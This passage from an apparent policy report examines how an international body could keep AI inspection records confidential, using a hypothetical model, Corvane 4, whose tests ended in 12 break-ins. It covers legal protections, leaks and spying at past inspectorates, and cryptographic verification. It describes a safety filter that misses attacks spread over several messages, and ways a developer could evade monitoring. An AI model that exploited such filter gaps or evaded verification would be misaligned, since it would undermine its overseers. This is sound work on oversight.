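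| Security | Unrepaired weaknesses, ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, guards and locks at a data centre | Criminals and hostile states | When everyone exposed has fixed the weakness, which may be never |
| State secrets | Military uses of a model, weak points in national infrastructure, how an intelligence agency found a hidden site | Other governments | When the state decides |

One finding can belong to all three classes. Suppose that in one of its 12 successful break-ins, Corvane 4 used a software flaw that nobody had known about, and that the same software runs part of Arden's power grid. The flaw is a security secret until the software's maker fixes it. The grid's vulnerability is a state secret. The transcript of the break-in also contains the model's step-by-step reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model.

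These classes call for different action. Someone has to tell the software's maker about the flaw at once so that it can be repaired, but Arden's government might prefer to tell nobody, especially if its spies could use the flaw abroad. An agreement should settle in advance that warning the maker takes priority. The inspectors should also label each field separately. If the strictest label applied to the whole record, the score of 12 could stay secret for as long as Arden worried about its grid, although an attacker could learn nothing about the grid from the score alone.

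### What each legal tool can do

A duty of confidence forbids people to pass on what they learn. It can come from a statute, an employment contract or a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a restrictive agreement. However, any penalty comes only after a leak, and a company is unlikely to recover its losses from a foreign intelligence service.

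People can also misuse a secret without disclosing it. An official who tests Corvane 4 in the morning and advises Arden's army in the afternoon can base his advice on what he learned without revealing it. Some laws therefore limit use as well as disclosure. Under the EU's competition rules, for example, officials may use information from a company inspection only for the purpose they collected it for. Breaches of these limits are hard to prove, because outsiders see only a decision that could have had other reasons.

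International organisations usually have immunity for their archives. A 1946 convention makes all documents that the United Nations owns or holds inviolable "wherever located", so courts and police cannot demand them. An AI secretariat would need the same protection. Without it, Corvane could sue a rival in the country where the secretariat is based and ask the court for the rival's inspection records.

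Immunity does not cover the copies that governments and developers keep, and it does not stop hackers. It may also end once a document is public. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a court could admit as evidence an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, even though a similar rule protects embassy archives. Immunity also disadvantages victims, because a hospital harmed by Corvane 4 could not make the secretariat hand over the record that would support its claim.

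National institutes hold copies as well, and in many countries anyone can ask a public body for its documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, exempts three kinds of report from the state's public records law: incident reports, assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and reports from employees. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has similar exemptions and also covers unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes. But each exemption applies only to requests under that state's law. If 40 governments hold a record, a journalist or competitor can request it from all of them and needs only one with a weak exemption to get it. Members could agree to give a government access only after it has passed a suitable exemption.

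Export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, could obstruct inspections. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so a foreign inspector might need a licence to read a screen in California. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. If a similar rule returned, a host state could stop an inspection by delaying a licence application. American regulations already contain an exception for items that the OPCW needs for its inspections, and an AI agreement would need a similar exception. Until one exists, a database should record a missing licence as a refusal.

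Inspectors who change jobs are harder to regulate, because they cannot return what they remember. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditing and industry. The field is small, and of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's law by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't suggest misconduct, but a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

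California also voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a cooling-off rule might have to come from a statute or treaty. After a year away from the industry, an inspector's knowledge of release dates would be worthless, but knowledge of an efficient training method might still be valuable. A much longer ban would discourage people from becoming inspectors.

### The wording of three AI laws

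The EU's AI Act, SB 53 and SB 315 all protect trade secrets and national security. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep information confidential after they obtain it, while the two American laws mostly cover what a developer may remove before publishing.

| | EU AI Act, Article 78 | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | A duty of confidence on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act | Redaction by the developer; officials limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a "specific need to know" | As in California, plus security rules that the developer may impose on its auditor |
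| Grounds | Intellectual property, business secrets and source code; inspections and investigations; public and national security; legal proceedings; classified information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, other laws | As in California |
| Who checks a redaction | The article sets out no procedure | Nobody in particular | The yearly auditor, who sees the unredacted text |
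| The original material | Authorities delete data they no longer need | The developer keeps redacted information for five years | As in California; the developer keeps the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five more years |
| Sharing abroad | Allowed with foreign regulators bound by a confidentiality arrangement | Foreign bodies are not among the listed recipients of incident reports | As in California |

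The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the reasons for Article 78, links confidentiality to trust between authorities, since a regulator will not send a file to another country's regulator if it expects the file to leak. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a related principle, that more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model owes information to companies that build on the model, but only a summary of the training content to the public.

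The American redaction clauses are almost identical. A developer may remove only what is "necessary" to protect the listed interests. It must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only as far as those interests allow. A developer could therefore withhold a passage and most of the reason for withholding it.

Unlike California, Illinois will require an independent auditor to review each large developer every year, starting in January 2028. The auditor will have access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The audit covers compliance with the section that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor who finds an unjustified redaction should report it. California's bill had included audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped them, according to the California State Assembly.

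In Illinois, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. It then publishes the audit report with its own redactions and sends the same version to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but again with redactions. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, though the law does not explain how.

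A large developer might well choose to pay a fine rather than publish embarrassing information, because the fines are small relative to its revenue. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as publishing a document that does not comply, and up to $3 million for each later one. California can fine one up to $1 million per violation. Both laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

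None of the three laws clearly allows anyone to send results to an international database. California and Illinois list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports. Article 78 permits exchanges with the regulators of other countries, but an international secretariat may not count as one. The American whistleblower clauses do not mention an international body either, so they would not protect an employee at Corvane who sent it a tip. They also cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of serious incidents.

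### When a trade secret hides a safety failure

Companies can call almost anything inside a model a trade secret, including the reason it failed. Ian Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that the AI Act makes this too easy. In his view, a company can obstruct a regulator merely by claiming that something is confidential, and the regulator must then fight for the right to see it.

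Gauci overstates what Article 78 does. The article restricts what officials may do with information they have obtained, and does not give companies a general right to withhold it. A company that wanted to obstruct an inspection would mainly rely on the rule that authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary", because it could dispute what is necessary. Gauci was also predicting how companies would behave, since he wrote in July 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. His claim that the article has no procedure for settling disputes over what is necessary is better supported.

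Gauci finds part of a remedy in a February 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as a bad risk. When she asked how the check had reached this result, the firm behind it, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, cited trade secrets. According to Gauci, the court held that a company cannot refuse outright on this ground. A court or supervisory authority must decide what the law protects, weighing the secret against the other person's rights. The case concerned data protection law, so it does not settle what an AI inspector may see, but the principle that a company should not judge its own claim to secrecy applies equally to AI inspections.

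Gauci proposes requiring companies to prove within 30 days that disclosure would cause a specific harm. If they fail, the authority would automatically get the material in a secure facility, where cleared experts could read it. He also wants independent technical assessors, because many regulators lack the specialist knowledge that complex AI systems require.

A developer could object that a presumption in favour of disclosure encourages regulators to ask for more than they need, and that everything they collect may leak. The secure facility removes most of this concern, because assessors can read a document there without the authority keeping a copy. The 30-day limit would be too long for a database of inspections, since Corvane's whole record takes only five weeks.

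Suppose Corvane asks Arden's institute to delete this sentence from the draft: "To save computing costs, the filter examines each message separately." The sentence reveals how Corvane built its filter and why. It also explains the three break-ins that happened with the safeguards on. Without it, a foreign regulator would see the score but not know that the same fault affects every long conversation.

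A reviewer with no ties to Corvane, Arden or a rival developer could settle the matter within a week. Corvane would have to name the harm it expects. The reviewer would then ask whether the deletion removes anything readers need to judge the conclusion, and whether different wording could protect the rest. Here the sentence could become "The filter does not detect an attack spread over several messages", which omits the design and the cost but keeps the failure. Even this version should go only to institutes and exposed developers until Corvane has repaired the filter. If the reviewer missed the deadline, other institutes should be allowed to read the original under a duty of secrecy, so that Corvane would gain little by prolonging the dispute.

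### Spying and accusations of spying

Inspections can also fail to keep secrets when a government uses them to spy. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It relied heavily on staff and equipment that governments lent it. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported, citing American officials and documents, that US intelligence had used the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The report gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying.

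The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let UN inspectors back in until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed them for years before the report, so the spying does not explain the whole gap, but it gave Iraq a much better excuse to keep them out. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that they get nothing back.

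A duty of confidence would not have prevented this, because the governments that supplied the inspectors were themselves misusing the access. An AI secretariat could reduce the danger by employing its own inspectors and choosing their equipment. That would be expensive, and most people with the necessary skills come from the countries that have most to gain from spying on one another.

Iran accuses the IAEA of similar behaviour. In June 2025 Iranian state media claimed that documents taken from Israel showed that the agency had passed on the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Outsiders have not confirmed this, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, rejected accusations that it had worked for Israel. Grossi also complained to reporters on 9 June that Iranian authorities had obtained confidential agency documents.

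Israel attacked Iran four days later, and the United States joined in. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and inspectors left the country in early July. The bombing was probably a much stronger reason for the suspension than the alleged leak, but the two are hard to separate because Iran claimed the agency had helped its attackers. An accusation of leaking can damage cooperation even if it is false.

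An agency accused of a leak needs a record of who opened which file, like the logs that the OPCW keeps. Even a complete log cannot show what an authorised reader said afterwards. An AI database could avoid part of the problem by leaving out names. According to Corvane's record, inspectors interviewed four members of the security team, and no foreign regulator needs to know who they were.

### Three attacks from outside

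On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's computer network from outside its headquarters in The Hague. The organisation was then working on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and on a reported chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Netherlands expelled the men the same day and made the case public in October. Russia said the trip was routine.

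No data are known to have been lost. According to the Dutch government, the men had also planned to travel to Switzerland, where they had shown interest in a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. A secretariat would therefore have to protect its partners' networks as well as its own. In July 2020 the EU sanctioned all four men, among the first sanctions it had imposed for cyberattacks. The host country's counter-intelligence service stopped the attempt, which the OPCW's confidentiality policy and immunity had failed to do. A secretariat in a country without a capable counter-intelligence service would be at greater risk.

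In December 2020, while the European Medicines Agency was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines, it announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. BioNTech said the attackers had accessed documents from the application for the vaccine it had developed with Pfizer, and Moderna later reported that documents about its own vaccine were affected. Some of the stolen material, including confidential emails about the assessment, appeared on the internet in January 2021. The agency warned that the attackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could damage trust in vaccines.

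The agency kept to its timetable for the vaccines and supported a criminal investigation. It could not recover the documents, and it had to deny parts of the leak while other parts were real. An AI database would face the same problem if someone published Corvane's record with the 12 changed to 2, or to 32. The signed copies held by the secretariat and by Arden's institute would show which number was right. But if the true record were still confidential, the secretariat would have to publish at least the score to prove that the altered one was false.

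Canada reported the most recent case. Its foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, runs an online system where exporters apply for permits, including those for military goods. The ministry learned of a breach on 25 November 2026, took the system offline until 28 November and announced the breach two days later, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026). The breach affected some 125,000 documents and about 4,600 people and organisations, all of whom the ministry had contacted by 2 December.

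Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* reports that nearly 3,500 of the more than 5,700 permits in the system for 2025 concerned munitions. According to the article, hackers "obtained" the files, but the Canadian government has said only that the breach "affected" them. Officials have not described the types of data or named the attackers. They believe the attackers used AI tools but have not explained why.

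The case matters for AI inspections because a permit system resembles a chip registry. Both list who is sending sensitive goods to whom, and companies have to supply the information whether or not they trust the government's computers. Canada had set up its system to keep military technology from people who shouldn't have it, but the applications became a target, and a registry of every large chip cluster in the world would be a much bigger one.

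The response so far has been modest. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study AI-enabled attacks and defences, Global News (2026) reported on 3 December. He did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the government's own cyber defences needed more money. Intruders had already breached the same foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, in January 2024 and accessed the personal information of users and employees, according to Daily Hive's *Investigation ongoing after Global Affairs Canada hit by cyber attack* (2024). Nothing published so far connects the two attacks. Still, two breaches in under three years at a rich country's foreign ministry suggest that an AI secretariat should plan for a successful intrusion.

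### What to keep and what to delete

Attackers cannot steal what an inspection body never collected or has already deleted. If an archive has a 3% chance of a serious breach each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is about 14% over five years and 26% over ten. Deleting material early reduces that risk, which is the reasoning behind the EU's rule.

But nobody can recheck evidence that is gone. If Arden's institute had deleted its 80 transcripts when the record entered the database in April, it could not have found the marking error in May, and Corvane could never have settled its argument about the password file. California and Illinois make developers keep the originals for this reason, though developers also have the most to hide.

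The choice is easier for each kind of material than for a whole record. The periods below are illustrations.

| Material from the Corvane inspection | How long a leak could do harm | Why someone might need it again | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and test conditions | Mostly until release | To compare Corvane 4 with later models | Keep permanently in the database |
| Transcripts of the 80 runs | Until the weaknesses are fixed; longer for the model's reasoning | To settle disputes and find marking errors | Keep at the institute until two years after Corvane withdraws the model |
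| Exact wording that beat the safeguards | As long as any model is exposed to it | To retest Corvane's filter and check later models | Keep offline at the institute and review every year |
| Names of the staff interviewed | Indefinitely | To ask a follow-up question | Keep at the institute, apart from the record, until the conclusion is final |
| Floor plans and guard schedules | As long as the site operates | Rarely | Read on site and take no copy |

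The wording that got past the safeguards is the most difficult item to handle. It is short enough to memorise, it may work on future models, and the institute needs it for every retest. With a yearly review, someone at least has to justify keeping it.

When the institute deletes a file, it should record the date, the reason, who approved the deletion and the file's digital fingerprint. If Corvane later produced its own copy to challenge the result, the fingerprint would show whether it was the same file. This works only if Corvane has kept a copy, so the agreement should require the developer to store its copy of the test logs for as long as the conclusion can be disputed. If Corvane claimed to have lost a log that would have counted against it, the secretariat should leave the original finding in place.

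## Sharing a finding without sharing the evidence

Arden's institute can recognise a deleted file by its fingerprint without keeping the file. Other cryptographic methods would let foreign governments check the institute's results without receiving the weights, transcripts or test tasks. Some of these methods are old and need little computing power, but those that could reveal the most about a model to an inspector are still prototypes.

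### Depositing a fingerprint

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files with the same string.

On 17 March 2028 Corvane could deposit a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the staff-use logs that it refused to show the inspectors. Cryptographers call this kind of deposit a commitment. If a dispute arose in September, Corvane would give the logs to a reviewer, who would hash them and compare the result with the deposit. A match would show that nobody had edited the logs since March, but not that they were true or complete then. Corvane could also prevent the check by claiming to have lost the logs.

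Short answers need extra protection because they are easy to guess. If the institute commits to its conclusion before the reviewers have finished by depositing the plain fingerprint of the word "fail", anyone can hash "pass" and "fail" and see which matches. A score out of 40 could be found the same way in at most 41 guesses.

The institute should therefore put a random value of 32 bytes in front of the word and hash the two together. A snooper would then also have to guess the random value, out of 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possibilities. To open the commitment, the institute publishes the word and the random value. It cannot switch to "pass" then, because it would need a different random value that gives the same string with that word.

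The secretariat should accept only one commitment for each inspection. Otherwise an institute could deposit one for "pass" and one for "fail", and later open whichever suited it. The institute must also keep the random value safe, since nobody can open the commitment without it.

### A log that reveals tampering

Member governments also need protection against the secretariat, which could quietly alter an old record. A hash tree lets each government detect such a change by keeping only a 32-byte hash, rather than a copy of the whole database, which would give every government everyone's secrets.

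For example, suppose a toy tree has four records, each with a two-digit number as its fingerprint. The rule for combining two neighbours is to add three times the left number to seven times the right number and keep the last two digits.

| Level of the tree | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of records 1 to 4 | 17, 42, 63, 88 |
| Each pair combined | 45, 05 |
| Top | 70 |

Every government saves the top number, 70. If the secretariat later changes record 2 and its fingerprint becomes 43, the first pair gives 52 and the top number becomes 91, so every government can see that a record has changed.

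A regulator that has received record 2 can also check that the record belongs to the tree. It hashes the record and gets 42, and the secretariat supplies the numbers 17 and 05. The regulator combines 17 with 42 to get 45, then 45 with 05 to get 70. It never sees the other three records. A real tree uses a cryptographic hash function, because anyone could find numbers that produce a false match with the simple one used here.

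Each level has half as many entries as the one below. A tree of 4,096 (2¹²) records therefore has 12 levels above the records, and a proof takes 12 hashes, or 384 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the database to 8,192 records adds one hash to the proof.

Short records are as easy to guess from their hashes here as in a commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, includes a separate random value in every entry of its tree.

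The secretariat could still show one tree to Arden and another to everyone else, so governments have to compare the top values of the trees they were shown from time to time. Whenever the log grows, the secretariat must also use another short list of hashes to prove that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. The tree cannot show that a record is missing if nobody submitted it.

### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

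Scher and Thiergart suggest testing another country's model in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that is meant to be unreadable even to the computer's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's memory and measures the code loaded into it. The processor then signs a report of that measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This step, called remote attestation, lets a distant reader who trusts the manufacturer check which program is running.

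An inspection of Corvane 4 could use an enclave as follows:

1. Corvane and the institute agree on the program that will run and on who will receive the result.
2. Both check the signed report. Corvane then sends in its encrypted weights, and the institute sends its encrypted tasks.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as "12 of 40".
4. A second signed report ties that result to the fingerprints of the weights and the tasks.

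*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar procedure in which the enclave publishes the final report in a public log. A customer could later get evidence that an answer came from the model that passed the audit.

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, reported a test of this kind on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the model ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 chip and answered unused prompts from an established safety test. Google could not see the prompts, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts. An earlier trial, in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute,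 used GPT-2, a small and already very old model, and replaced confidential questions with five rows from a public dataset.

The partners had planned for AVERI to approve code without reading the secret parts. They would split Google's program into small pieces and let the secret pieces call only listed functions that could not reach the network. In practice, they could not inspect or restrict all the code. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google on some points that the enclave was meant to settle.

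The computing overhead was apparently small. The technical report puts it below 5%, but this figure comes from measurements by NVIDIA, the chip's maker, rather than from the test itself. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which MINT Research describes as the bottleneck. These might become cheaper with repetition, at least when the same developer and institute work together again.

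Scale is a harder problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, judges current enclaves generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. It also says that enclaves give limited protection against people who can physically tamper with the chips. This matters most if a hostile government controls the data centre. Corvane's test would also be more complicated than a list of prompts, because the simulated networks and hacking tools would have to run inside the enclave.

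### Proving which model gave an answer

Readers who don't trust a chip manufacturer could rely instead on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement would be that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question, and the secret would be the model's weights.

The proof turns a long calculation into equations that a reader can check at a few random points. Suppose someone claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 2. The correct result is x² + 3x + 2, which differs from the claim by x, so the two agree only when x is 0. A reader who picks x at random from two billion numbers will almost certainly find the mistake.

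A proof system combines billions of steps from a model's calculation into much larger equations of this kind. A false step would then show up at nearly every point the checker might choose. The prover must commit to its numbers before it learns the random points, so it cannot choose numbers just to pass. Extra random numbers mask the values the checker sees.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. The developer first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and can then attach a proof to each answer. One commitment is enough for some 16 million requests. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar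 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), proving 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the same model took an earlier system 14.3 hours and would take FlashProve about 9 seconds.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers longer texts but does not hide the weights. Each proof reveals some values calculated from them, and after about 20,000 proofs a reader could work out the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

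A faster approach is to use a hash tree to commit to every step of the computation, then reveal a random selection of steps. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found this far faster than zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, but each check reveals some of the weights. Random checks can also miss rare cheating. If a tenth of the steps were false, 50 checks would find at least one about 99.5% of the time, but if one step in 1,000 were false, the figure would be only about 5%.

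| Method | Model | Time to produce a proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one answer | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Hash tree with random checks | Same comparison | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, then far less for each check | About 3.4 MB | 0.01 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
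| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

The times come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents, according to Solberg. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

The proving time might be acceptable for an inspection. If Corvane's 80 test runs averaged 100,000 tokens each, FlashProve could in principle prove all 8 million tokens in about 20 hours on one H100. But it can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Infobae, and the institute could not split a run into pieces that short because each step of a break-in depends on everything before it. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof also covers only the one token that follows the text. An optional setting covers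 a whole answer, but with a looser test.

A reader also needs the question and the answer to check one of these proofs. Corvane could keep its weights secret, but a foreign regulator would have to see the transcripts, including the working attacks, to confirm the 12 break-ins. An enclave can hide both the tasks and the weights.

### The proved model may not be the one people use

Commercial models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once. FlashProve and Sable instead prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so every correct calculation gives exactly the same result.

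The two versions can behave differently. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. That loss would be acceptable for many purposes, but Corvane 4 fails its inspection by two break-ins, and a slightly different version might complete 10 or 14 of the 40 break-ins.

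Solberg argues that companies should give customers the whole-number version. In his own software, that version ran at 79% of the speed of a common compressed format when serving 32 requests together. Song objects that companies do not run such versions, and that an honest company could fail to produce a proof when the whole-number version disagrees with the one it runs. *FlashProve-Next* therefore checks random parts of the original calculation and allows for small rounding errors.

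Under that approach's default setting, a company could skip just under half of the required computing every time and still pass. Lowering this share to a tenth would take 2,073 random checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song, an independent researcher, reports that one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, so the method is far from routine use on frontier models.

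Inspectors can avoid part of the problem by testing the exact version that the proof covers and customers receive, but the software still has to be trusted. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's team checked the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

### Confirming how much computing a developer used

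An enclave could also check a data centre's account of how it used its chip-hours. For the 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, it would read the operator's job logs and might report only that the logs cover 98% of the available chip-hours and contain no forbidden run. The inspector would not see what the company was training.

The operator writes the logs, so someone has to check them against outside evidence. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them working hard draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the logs show half the chips idle while the power meter still reads about 7 megawatts, the operator needs to explain the mismatch. The *AViD Workshop 2026* account notes that power readings are imprecise, but describes this as an advantage where countries worry about revealing commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues also suggest placing approved devices on the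 cables between chips to copy the traffic for confidential analysis. They expect states to be able to evade both chip-based and external monitoring until the technology improves substantially.

Anthropic suggested that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). Such proofs could show that an operator was using its chips to answer customers rather than to train a new model. But if the operator had spent 20 million chip-hours on answers, proving all of them would take at least 1.4 billion more chip-hours. The operator could prove only a random sample.

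Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. At the slower speed, proving a training run of 10 trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years, so these proofs too could cover only a sample of the run.

### Keys that nobody holds alone

Arden's institute could encrypt the transcripts it keeps in case of a dispute and divide the key among several holders, so that no single government or company could read them.

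Suppose the key is the number 42. The institute makes 42 the starting height of a straight line, picks a random slope, say 5, and gives three holders the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 47, 52 and 57. Any two holders can work out the key together. For example, the holders of 47 and 57 can see that the line rises 10 over two steps, or 5 a step, so they subtract 5 from 47 to get 42. A holder who has only 52 can't find the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through 52. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing.

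With a curve instead of a line, the institute could let any three of five holders, but no fewer, open the transcripts. The holders might be Corvane, Arden's institute, the secretariat and two foreign institutes. Corvane and Arden's institute could not then open the transcripts by themselves or block a review that the other three wanted.

If each of the five holders had a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of thieves getting at least three shares that year would be about 0.12%. For a single key kept in one place, the risk would be 5%. The 0.12% estimate is too low if all five holders use the same flawed software.

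The person who creates the key might keep a copy, though an enclave could create it instead. A split key also gives no protection after the holders have opened a file, and it doesn't show whether the transcripts are genuine. The institute would still need to commit to the transcripts' fingerprints before encrypting them.

### Ten developers are a small crowd

Removing a developer's name is much simpler than any of this, but it hides little if the database covers only about ten frontier developers. Suppose an anonymous record shows that inspectors examined an unreleased model in March and that its host state is Arden. If four of the ten developers are in Arden and only one of those four had an unreleased model ready in March, anyone who knows this can identify the developer.

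Totals can reveal just as much. Suppose the secretariat publishes the number of successful break-ins across all inspected models:

| Date in 2028 | Models inspected | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 9 | 61 |
| 21 April | 10 | 73 |

Anyone who knows that Corvane's record entered the database on 21 April can subtract the earlier total, 61, from the new total, 73, and learn that its score was 12. Publishing averages instead would not help, because readers can multiply them by the number of models to recover the totals. If the secretariat waited until two new records had arrived, each of the two developers could subtract its own score from the increase and find the other's.

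Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics with deliberate random errors, so that one participant's data has only a limited effect on what readers see. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. For a count of failures, one common method is to add noise with a standard deviation of

√2 / ε

At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose 2 of 8 inspected developers failed. The secretariat adds the noise to 2 and publishes the result, which might be 3.1 or 0.8. The noise lies between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, so a reader who sees a 2 can conclude only that between 0 and 5 developers failed. After rounding, the published count would be correct only 39% of the time. In about one case in nine it would be zero or less, which would suggest that nobody had failed.

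Corvane would still not be fully protected. At ε = 1, its result can change the probability of any published number by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7. A reader who knew the other seven results and thought there was a 50% chance that Corvane had failed could become up to 73% sure that it had. If the secretariat published the same count four times with fresh noise each time, the factor could reach 55 and the reader could become 98% sure.

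This method works much better for large counts. An error of 1.4 would hardly matter in the 688 ship detentions that the Paris MoU reported for 2025. With eight developers, the secretariat would do better to restrict access to the exact count than to publish an inexact one from which readers could learn almost nothing.

### A genuine record of a poor inspection

All of these methods depend on their inputs. An enclave would have run Corvane's test as agreed, including the stray password file, and signed the result of 12. A hash tree would then have preserved that result unchanged. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was still at an early stage, so inspectors might be unable to verify many important properties even with perfect security. Another expert still has to look at the evidence to judge whether the tasks were suitable and the testers competent.

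The methods also cannot show that a declaration is complete. Arden could commit to its list of chips, prove that the list had not changed and have an enclave correctly add up every declared chip-hour, all without declaring the 2,000 chips in the warehouse. Only outside sources, intelligence or tips could reveal them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to being ready for use than monitoring of the chips, but whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

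## Who would run the database and who would join

Corvane employees who knew about the undeclared chips would tell only a body they trusted to protect them. No such body exists for AI. Governments, scientists and companies proposed several in 2026, mostly to test models or collect incident reports, but hardly any of the proposals specified who would keep inspectors' results.

### What the proposals say about records

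Norway and Finland started the largest government initiative. The office of Finland's president published its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement does not mention inspection records, which an institution would need for verification.

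Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. President Trump dismissed such efforts as a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his UN speech on 22 September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

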